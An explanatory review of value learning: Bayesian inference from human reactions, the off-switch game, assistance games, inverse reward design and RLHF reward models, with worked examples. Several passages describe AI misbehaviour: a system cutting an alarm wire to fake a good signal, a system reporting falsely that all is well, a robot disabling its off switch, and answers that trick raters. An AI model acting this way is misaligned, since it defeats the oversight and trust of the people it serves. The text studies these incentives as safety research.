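# Learning human values from feedback: how an AI system should read human reactions to harm

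## Learning what people value from how they react

Value learning is the field of AI safety research that studies how an artificial system could find out what people care about from what they say and do, so that programmers don't have to write it all down in advance. The system could learn from any human response that could carry information about value, such as a rating, a correction, a protest, a frightened face, or a hand on the off switch. Such reactions are plentiful but hard to interpret. An engineer who shouts "stop" may have seen a disaster coming or may have misread a gauge. A system will eventually do great damage if it ignores every shout, but it will get very little done if it obeys them all. Deciding which shouts to obey matters most for catastrophes, which are so bad or so irreversible that a system must not learn about them by causing them.

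### Why not write the values down?

Much of the theory treats an AI system as a maximiser. The system has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and it picks the action whose outcomes score highest on average. The obvious way to give the system this function is to write one.

Researchers who wrote reward functions by hand for self-driving cars did not do well. A reward function scores each step of a trip, and the scores add up to the trip's utility. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined such functions from published research. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone with a stake prefers the parked car, but seven of the nine functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher score.

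The other two ranked outcomes in the right order but were still wrong about how bad they were. Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which each function would score driving no better than staying parked. For the strictest of the nine, that rate was 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the function by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably, which may be why nobody noticed the problem.

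A more capable system makes the problem worse. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of removing cancer cells from a human body without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Soares also discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then build a system that brings about as much recognised happiness as possible. The most efficient way to do that is to manufacture enormous numbers of tiny smiling dolls, a flaw Hibbard later conceded.

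Forbidding the dolls would not help much, because the system would still seek the highest count and would move on to the next easiest method, such as drugs or direct brain stimulation. The goal specifies how many things look happy but not whether they are people, so an optimiser can push what is left unspecified to an extreme. Intelligence does not fix this, because a system could understand what its designers meant and have no motive to act on it, much as people who know that sex evolved for reproduction still use contraceptives.

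Soares's alternative is to train a system on labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. Programmers already train cat recognisers this way, because nobody can write a formal definition that picks out cats in a video. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likens the approach to the way children acquire values. The difficulty then is to choose examples that teach the intended distinction. Soares retells an old parable about a classifier trained to detect tanks hidden in a forest. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day, so the classifier learned to detect clouds. Similarly, someone who assembles examples of happy people (good) and suffering people (bad) will probably not think to include a smiling doll (worthless). A safe learner would have to notice where its examples leave a question open, and ask. Soares regards that as an unsolved problem, partly because a system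 might spend weeks asking about wind patterns before asking whether brains matter.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already proposed a formal version of the idea. His target was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much of a reward signal as it can. Human goals are not a signal, so a very capable system of this kind would often work against the people who built it. Dewey's replacement, the value learner, starts out unsure which utility function is right. It holds a pool of candidates, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it observes the world. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay, explains the rule for choosing an action in plain words, and in symbols it comes to this:

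$$\text{value of action } a=\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible future history of actions and observations, and $U$ is a candidate utility function. The system scores each future with every candidate function, weights each score by that candidate's probability given that future, and averages over the futures the action might lead to.

Value learning differs from reinforcement learning when a signal is easy to fake. A system rewarded for every hour without an alarm has a reason to cut the siren's wire. A value learner with a sensible account of evidence gains nothing by cutting it, because silence from a disconnected siren is not evidence of whether people are content. Dewey claims that a value learner can learn any utility function if its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence, but doing that is most of the difficulty.

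Shah (2018) explains in *What is ambitious value learning?* why the evidence needs so much interpretation. A system that only imitates people will at best match them. To do better than people by their own standards, it needs to know which of their actions were mistakes, which requires a theory of human error.

### From a reaction to a belief

A value learner needs two ingredients before any reaction arrives. One is a prior, the probability it gives to each hypothesis at the outset. The other is a human model: its assumption about how likely each reaction is, given what the person values and knows. When a reaction comes in, the human model yields a likelihood for each hypothesis, which is the probability of seeing that reaction if the hypothesis were true. Bayes's rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The outcome is the posterior, the system's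 revised belief. For a reaction $c$ and candidate utility functions $U$:

$$P(U\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid U)\,P(U)}{\sum_{U'}P(c\mid U')\,P(U')}$$

The usual human model has people choosing better options more often, with mistakes that become exponentially rarer as they become more costly. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the model to cover almost any reaction, by treating each one as a choice from a set of options $C$:

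$$P(c\mid U)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,U(c))}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\beta\,U(c'))}$$

$U(c)$ is the utility of whatever follows if the person picks option $c$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta=0$ the person is equally likely to pick any option, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always pick the best one.

The options need not be presented explicitly. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so they have in effect chosen stopping it over letting it continue. Other researchers have studied this situation as the off-switch game. Jeon and colleagues conclude that if someone switches off a robot in a panic, the robot should infer that its plan was terrible and avoid similar plans in future.

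Researchers still routinely use the formula. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to the off switch in exactly this form. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe it as the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers typically set one $\beta$ for everybody. Horter and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate whether each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lower $\beta$ where it probably does, so that those choices affect the result less.

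The other part of Dewey's proposal, lasting uncertainty about which utility function is right, has been less widely adopted. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it among future directions. It gives the example of a system that proposes to reroute network traffic without knowing whether the operators would approve, and says the system should explain the trade-off and ask them. One obstacle is that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable for all but small problems, although *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds that approximate updating still works better than ignoring the uncertainty.

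### The dam and the alarm

Suppose a system plans to release water from a dam. It gives 99% to the hypothesis that the release is harmless, which would be worth +10, and 1% to the hypothesis that the release floods a town, which would be worth −800. Keeping the gates shut is worth 0. The expected utility of the release is

$$0.99\times 10+0.01\times(-800)=9.9-8=+1.9$$

so the system proceeds. Then the engineers raise the alarm.

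The system's human model is that engineers raise the alarm in 95% of floods and in 5% of harmless releases. Picture 10,000 releases like this one. A hundred would flood the town, and 95 of those would set off an alarm. The other 9,900 would do no harm, and 495 of those would set off an alarm too. So 95 alarms out of 590 are genuine, and the probability of a flood has gone from 1% to about 16%. The expected utility is now

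$$0.839\times 10+0.161\times(-800)\approx -120$$

and the system stops. (Silence would also have been informative. It would have cut the probability of a flood to about 0.05% and raised the expected utility to +9.6.)

The engineers are probably wrong, since the release has an 84% chance of being harmless. The system should still stop, because a 16% chance of losing a town outweighs a likely but modest gain. If it stopped only when the engineers were more likely right than wrong, it would open the gates.

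Now change the human model and leave everything else alone. Perhaps these engineers are nervous people who protest at a good many harmless releases.

| Harmless releases that draw an alarm | Probability of a flood after the alarm | Expected utility of the release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.1% | −120 | stop |
| 25% | 3.7% | −20 | stop |
| 50% | 1.9% | −5 | stop |
| 90% | 1.1% | +1.5 | proceed |

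The system will carry on over the protest only if it believes that engineers raise the alarm at more than about 77% of harmless releases. That is a demanding condition, which is reassuring, but it depends on what the system believes about the engineers rather than on how they actually behave. If the belief is wrong, the system will reach the wrong decision. Giving a protest less weight because human error could have produced it is called explaining away, and the system cannot tell from its own reasoning whether doing so is justified.

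The assumed severity matters just as much. With the original 5% false-alarm rate, the system would proceed despite the alarm if it scored the flood at −50. If it scored the flood at −1,000, it would have kept the gates shut even before the alarm. The alarm changes the system's decision only if the flood's score is between roughly −52 and −990, and the system cannot determine from the engineers' shouting what the right score is, or even whether it falls in that range.

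Suppose we try to derive the 95% and the 5% by assuming that the engineers know exactly what the release will do and choose between alarm and silence in the Boltzmann-rational way. A $\beta$ of about 0.29 gives the 5% rate of false alarms, but it also makes the probability of a missed flood around one in $10^{102}$, because missing one would do so much harm. Real engineers do miss floods, usually because they did not see them coming, and the formula does not account for that. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the more general point that a person would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly to be perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

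The formula also fails in the other direction. At $\beta=0$ the engineers protest at random, half the time, and any higher value makes false alarms rarer, so the formula cannot produce a false-alarm rate of 77%. A system with this human model could conclude that the engineers were erratic, but never that they were habitually overcautious, however many harmless releases they protested at, unless its designers had allowed for that kind of mistake.

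Experiments suggest that a learner most needs to identify the kind of mistake people make. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner that assumed Boltzmann noise did very badly when the simulated person was actually short-sighted, while one that assumed short-sightedness but had the details wrong often did much better. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the human model can in principle produce an arbitrarily large error about what people want. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error about what people want grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Observation alone will not always correct the human model, since behaviour alone provably does not determine a person's values.

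### What a reaction may reveal

The dam system was unsure where the water would go. The same arithmetic would work for a system that could predict exactly which field would flood but was unsure whether people cared about it. However, the two systems should learn quite different lessons for next time. What a system learns from alarm about the water's path applies to this river, while what it learns from alarm about the field, which may be a burial ground, applies to every plan that affects such a place.

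A reaction can reveal a fact about the outcome, what the person values, or an error the person has made, as when an engineer misreads a gauge. The reaction may also be unrelated to the outcome because the signal is faulty, as when a siren short-circuits or someone reacts to a false report. In Soares's example of a false report, an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding, and the system abandons the friend somewhere dangerous and reports that all is well. The operator's relief is sincere, but it provides no information about what happened to the friend.

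People routinely work back from an emotional reaction to the beliefs and desires behind it, which psychologists call reverse appraisal. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) reviews research on this. In one experiment, participants read about a woman who puts white powder in a colleague's coffee, sees the colleague live or die, and then shows a reaction such as surprise. They judged whether she had thought the powder was sugar or poison and whether she had wanted to do harm. A Bayesian model predicted their answers accurately. Surprise at a death suggests that she thought the powder was sugar and caused the death by mistake, not out of malice. To draw that conclusion, observers need to combine her expression with the outcome and a theory of how beliefs and desires produce emotions. *Deriving meaning from others' emotions* adds that observers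 use other people's emotions to judge how risky a situation is and what moral beliefs a person holds.

With less context the task gets much harder. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined their pay. The taxi gained 6 points for a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The six researchers then watched the films with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three from the viewers' faces. Five did better than chance on average, but only one by a margin unlikely to be luck, even though the game had just three objects and known stakes. A smile may mean satisfaction or frustration, and it may come before the event or well after it.

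Researchers disagree about how much of this sorting a system should attempt. Some treat reactions as evidence about a hidden utility function and think the system should weigh that evidence by Bayes's rule, as in the dam example. Much current practice treats reactions as labels and trains a model to predict what people would say about an outcome, but not why they would say it. Some researchers more cautiously propose that reactions to serious harm should set limits on what a system may do, whatever benefits it expects from crossing them. Others doubt that there is always a preference to infer, because people often have no settled preference until a question or an event makes them form one.

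## The view that reactions are evidence about a hidden utility function

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave this view its best-known form in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His three principles are that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can, that it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. An alarm or a protest is behaviour too, so the machine should weigh it as evidence along with everything else people do.

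The second principle looks odd at first, because uncertainty about an objective often makes no difference. A system can average its candidate utility functions into a single one, maximise that, and make exactly the same choices. The dam system did much the same thing when it valued the release at +1.9. But averaging at the outset is a mistake if more evidence could arrive before the system acts. Suppose the system announces the release, waits, and opens the gates only if the engineers stay silent. It then collects the +10 in 95% of harmless cases and suffers the −800 in only 5% of floods:

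$$0.99\times0.95\times10+0.01\times0.05\times(-800)=9.4-0.4\approx+9.0$$

The system calculates that listening is worth about 7 points more than releasing the water at once, even though nobody programmed it to respect engineers. The main attraction of Russell's approach is that a machine designed to help people, but uncertain how, already has a reason to let them stop it.

### One score that only the human knows

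Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues formalized this view in 2016 as the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from their actions. The game is cooperative because the person knows that a machine is trying to help and can act in ways that teach it.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game as follows. There are two players, a human and an assistant. At the start, chance draws a goal $\theta$ from a set of possible goals, and only the human sees it. At each step $t$ the human takes an action $a^H_t$, the assistant takes an action $a^R_t$, the state of the world $s_t$ changes, and both players receive the same reward. They do well to the extent that they maximise

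$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The assistant's strategy can depend on everything that it has seen both players do, but not on $\theta$.

Because the players share a score, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the human. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model earns a high score when raters approve of its answer, so an answer that tricks them into approving scores as well as a good one. In an assistance game, the score depends on $\theta$, regardless of what the human thinks of the result. Laidlaw and colleagues add that the assistant has a reason to ask questions, since the answers help it score. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes learning from human preferences as a special case of the assistance game in which the human's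 actions only inform the machine.

These are properties of the theoretical game. To train a real assistant, someone still has to compute the reward, and if they compute it incorrectly, the assistant will optimize for the wrong $\theta$.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot has a plan that would give the human a utility of $U$, but it is unsure what $U$ is. It can carry out the plan at once without oversight, announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

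| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would allow the plan | Payoff if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Announce the plan and wait | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Write $\pi(U)$ for the probability that the human lets a plan of utility $U$ go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

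$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Now suppose that the human is rational, and allows the plan exactly when $U$ is at least 0. The proof that $\Delta$ is never negative takes only a few lines. Split the robot's expectations into possible gains and possible losses:

$$G=\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\qquad L=\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)$$

Acting at once is worth $G-L$. Waiting is worth $G$, because the human blocks every plan that would do harm. Switching off is worth 0. So waiting beats acting by $L$ and beats switching off by $G$, which gives

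$$\Delta=\min\{G,\,L\}\ge 0$$

If the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, both quantities are positive and waiting is strictly the best choice, even if the robot is 99.9% sure that the plan is good.

The result is related to a theorem in decision theory that free information can't make a decision worse in expectation. It holds only if the human's use of the switch carries information about $U$. If lightning cut the robot's power at random, waiting for the lightning would be worth some fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which can't exceed the better of acting and switching off. A robot that thought the human used the switch at random would likewise have no reason to keep it working.

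Certainty also removes the robot's incentive to wait for a human's decision. If the robot is sure its plan is good, it expects a worse outcome whenever a human wrongly stops it, so it will wait only for a human who never makes that mistake.

### Asking about a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) recounts Russell's example of a personal assistant, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob doesn't know how much she would like the hotel, so it treats every value of her utility between −40 and 60 as equally likely.

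The average of that range is 10, so booking at once is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. If those were the only options, Rob would book. But Rob can also propose the booking and wait. There is a 60% chance that Alice's utility is positive, in which case she approves, and the average over those cases is 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth

$$0.6\times30+0.4\times0=18$$

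The gain is 8 because Alice's refusal prevents a 40% chance of a stay that would have left her worse off by 20 on average.

Neth then makes Rob more confident, with a belief that is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but he gains only half a point by doing so. The game doesn't count Alice's time. If it subtracted one point for answering a message, Rob should ask about the first hotel and book the second without asking.

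### When the human can be wrong

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their colleagues think there are cases where a robot should not defer to a human. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler can't judge how well the car is driving.

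To see how the two considerations trade off, suppose Alice makes Boltzmann-style mistakes, approving a stay of utility $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$. If she answered at random, asking would be worth only 5 to the less confident Rob, and it should book without consulting her. Asking is the better choice for this Rob as long as she misjudges stays worth $10$ or $-10$ points less than about 44% of the time. For the confident Rob, the limit is about 18%.

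Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The positive term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions track what is good for them. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. When $\mu=0$, the robot has no reason to prefer acting or stopping, so the subtracted term is zero and waiting is never worse than the alternatives, however noisy the human's decisions are.

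In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but extra uncertainty made the simulated robot more deferential and less useful. The loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it became worse at picking which plan to propose.

They also acknowledge that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Neth, Ryan Carey and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that deference can fail outside the theorem's assumptions.

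### Almost any behaviour can be evidence

An off switch conveys very little, since a person can only press it or leave it alone. People show what they want in many richer ways, and a value learner that used only one of them would miss most of the evidence. Jeon and colleagues apply their Boltzmann formula to all these kinds of behaviour. For each kind, the designer specifies the options the person was choosing from and a rule that translates each option into something the robot could do. They call this translation grounding, and it is necessary because a utility function applies directly only to what the robot does, so a person's shove or sentence has to be translated before it can be scored.

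| What the person does | Options they chose from | What the choice favours |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two robot behaviours | The two on show | The one they picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way they could have done it | The way they did it |
| Pushes a moving robot arm | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | Staying put over carrying on |
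| Punishes the robot | Reward or punishment | What they expected over what the robot did |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Every state the room could be in | Past behaviour that would leave it so |

A standard reinforcement learner would treat a punishment as a score of −1. But experiments show that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so a punishment may mean only that the robot did worse than usual. A learner that scored it as −1 could conclude that a decent plan was harmful.

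Once the system has a likelihood for each kind of behaviour, it can combine the evidence by multiplying the likelihoods. A demonstration during training, a push some time later and a shutdown after that all update the same belief about the utility function. The system can also work out which kind of feedback to request next. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful once the learner had a rough idea of the goal.

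Multiplying the likelihoods of several reactions assumes that the reactions are independent of each other once the utility function is fixed, which is doubtful in an emergency. If one engineer shouts and nine others shout because the first one did, a system that multiplies all ten likelihoods will assign far too high a probability to a flood.

Jeon and colleagues also point out that a person's choice of reaction is informative. Someone who switches a robot off could often have nudged it or told it to slow down instead, so switching it off suggests that a small correction would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types of reaction the meta-choice. It partly addresses a problem left open by the dam example, that an alarm alone gives little evidence of how bad the outcome would be. But the inference works only if the system knows which options the person had. Someone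 may hit the switch because it was the only control within reach. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### The written objective as evidence

Even a written objective is the result of human behaviour, and the programmer may have written it badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, a designer, again called Alice, has a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward function that favours dirt over grass and tests it on maps that contain both. Then the robot meets lava, which she never thought about. Her function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that takes the function literally may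 drive into it.

The proposal rests on one assumption: a designer is likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. For a written function $\tilde U$, a true utility function $U$ and a training environment $\tilde M$,

$$P(\tilde U\mid U)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\tilde U,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

where $\xi$ is what the robot does in $\tilde M$ when it pursues $\tilde U$. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with the designer choosing among reward functions she could have written. There was no lava in the training environment, so a utility function that hates lava and one that loves it would have led to the same behaviour there. The written function therefore provides no evidence about which is right, and the robot should remain as uncertain about lava as it was before it read it.

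This is a sensible way to read the self-driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined. A function tuned by trial and error is decent evidence about ordinary driving but very weak evidence about how bad a crash is.

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still enter it if it maximises expected utility, because averaging the utility functions that penalise lava with those that reward it can make lava look harmless. Hadfield-Menell and Milli's team therefore add risk-averse planning. The robot samples utility functions that fit the evidence, scores each possible path by its lowest utility under any of them, and picks the path with the highest score. This rule differs from the expected-utility rule in the off-switch game, and it makes the robot cautious about unfamiliar ground.

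They tested this in a grid world where 5% of the test map was lava and the training map had none. The robot entered the lava much less often than one that took its objective literally. It also did better when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training began to differ, because it headed for a target where the readings still matched. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still mostly avoided lava when the designer had defined the reward on the raw measurements. When she had first trained a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target, every method did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

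This result is encouraging for catastrophes, because the robot avoids a disaster, such as unfamiliar lava, even if nobody has ever reacted to it. But it also avoids pleasant surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot should then go back and ask the designer. The method also requires the true utility function, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. If the robot describes the ground in terms that can't distinguish lava from a lawn of the same colour, being cautious about the weights won't help.

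### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, the standard complaint about assistance games was that nobody could solve a large one. The assistant has to plan ahead while tracking its uncertainty about the goal, and the computation quickly becomes intractable. Earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid.

Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake. The assistant needs very little information to help with some tasks, such as digging out a foundation, but much more to add the decorations.

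Assistants trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, hardly helped. The best one built about 7% of the house. An assistant that doesn't know the goal places many blocks wrongly at first, so it mainly learned to do nothing. Some variants rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, to give it a clearer signal. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself, an incentive that the shared score removes.

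Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the system that mastered Go and chess, then uses those predictions to plan. They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble how companies train language models. One learned to predict how humans build, much as coding autocomplete predicts code. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant. They tested all three with a simulated human on houses that had not appeared in training.

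| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the simulated human placed or removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| Assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

People rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were especially impressed by how it responded to correction. When it built a wall too high and the player broke off a block or two, it inferred the right height and removed the remaining extra blocks, although nobody had specifically trained it to treat a broken block as a correction.

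Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the most obvious alternative, full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because raters would have struggled to judge single moves such as a step to the left. So the experiment shows that assistance games can beat imitation, but not how they compare with the method that most of the argument is about. The stakes are also low and the mistakes reversible, since the penalty for a misplaced block is one point and anyone can remove the block.

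Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of human behavior in the study, including one that approximates Boltzmann rationality, the standard formula. That model predicted real players poorly, and it finished 96% of a house in five minutes while the players finished 42%. The most useful assistants came from a model that combined planning with imitation of human play, recorded in only 18 sessions with five people. If the standard formula fits people this badly when they are following a blueprint, there is little reason to trust it for frightened people.

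### Assistance games since Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a plan for language models in which one model would play a person with a hidden task, another would assist, and a third would judge whether the task was completed. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory without any new training. Its assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and to weight each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its eventual action. It asks the question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

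This is a partial answer to Soares's worry about a system that spends weeks asking about wind patterns before it asks whether brains matter. A question about wind may remove a great deal of uncertainty, but if no answer would change what the system does, REVOIR has no reason to ask it. (It is no help if the possibility that brains matter never makes the list.)

On a set of simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answer afterwards, since acting and being corrected can be as informative as asking. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification as they reasoned more. All the users were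 simulated. Acting first and being corrected later is sensible only when people can undo the mistake, so an assistant of this kind needs a good estimate of which mistakes can be undone.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that it also matters whether the robot realises that people are trying to tell it something. In their example a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. The person wants shape A, which requires the next block to go at the side. Shape B can take the next block either at the side or on top. The robot starts out 75% sure of B, and the person puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that people build as though they were alone, it reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its probability for A becomes

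$$\frac{0.25\times1}{0.25\times1+0.75\times0.5}=0.4$$

That is still below a half, so the robot keeps building B. A block on top would have made the robot certain of B. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of B, neither move lets the person prevent the wrong shape, even though the person makes no mistakes and the robot updates its beliefs correctly by its own standards.

A robot that expects people to choose informative moves gets this right. It infers that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, where the meaning is clear, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games this inference identifies the goal in a single step. Other researchers have objected that it can mislead the robot if people are not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even then it makes the robot more responsive to what people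 do. The assumption that people are trying to inform seems safer for alarms than for most behaviour, because people usually shout to be heard.

There are also limits on how well any efficient algorithm can do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds and have to develop a shared understanding as they go. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee. Over time, the pair's average score approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

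The guarantee assumes that the human's preferences for every round are fixed in advance, so nothing the assistant does can change them. It also assumes that the assistant sees the true score after each round. That is reasonable for an assistant that books hotels every week, but a system that controls a dam would have to cause a flood before it could learn how bad the flood is.

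## The view that reactions are labels for a model to predict

An assistance game needs a model of the person, and people rarely behave as the model assumes. Developers of language models mostly use a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Then they train a network, the reward model, to predict the choice, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The person's choice serves as a label, like the word "cat" attached to a photograph, so developers don't have to work out what the person was thinking.

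### From a comparison to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, write it as follows, for a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_w)}}{e^{R(x,y_w)}+e^{R(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)$$

$R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and $\beta=1$, so the practice does contain a human model, though a very thin one. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

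$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked drain. One answer recommends a plunger. The other recommends mixing bleach with an acid cleaner, which would release chlorine gas. The reward model starts out with a higher score for the bleach, perhaps because that answer is longer and more detailed. The rater picks the plunger. The slope of the loss then pushes the plunger's score up by $1-\sigma$ and the other score down by the same amount. If the step size is 1 and the scores can move freely, two updates look like this:

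| | Plunger | Bleach and acid | Predicted chance that a rater picks the plunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 1.20 | 27% |
| After one update | 0.93 | 0.47 | 61% |
| After two updates | 1.32 | 0.08 | 77% |

(A real update changes the network's weights, so the scores of similar answers move too. That is how a reward model comes to score answers that nobody has labelled.)

The label records only which answer the rater preferred, so the update would have been the same if the bleach answer had been dull rather than harmful. The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so no particular score marks where harm begins.

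In the last stage, developers train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\eta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model might produce ungrammatical text that happens to score well. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the known solution, in which the best model produces each answer with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\eta}$. If the original model gave the two drain answers equally often, the trained one would still recommend bleach and acid 23% of the time at $\eta=1$, and 0.7% of the time at $\eta=0.25$. A low score makes an answer less likely but never impossible, which is a drawback if a single bad answer could be catastrophic.

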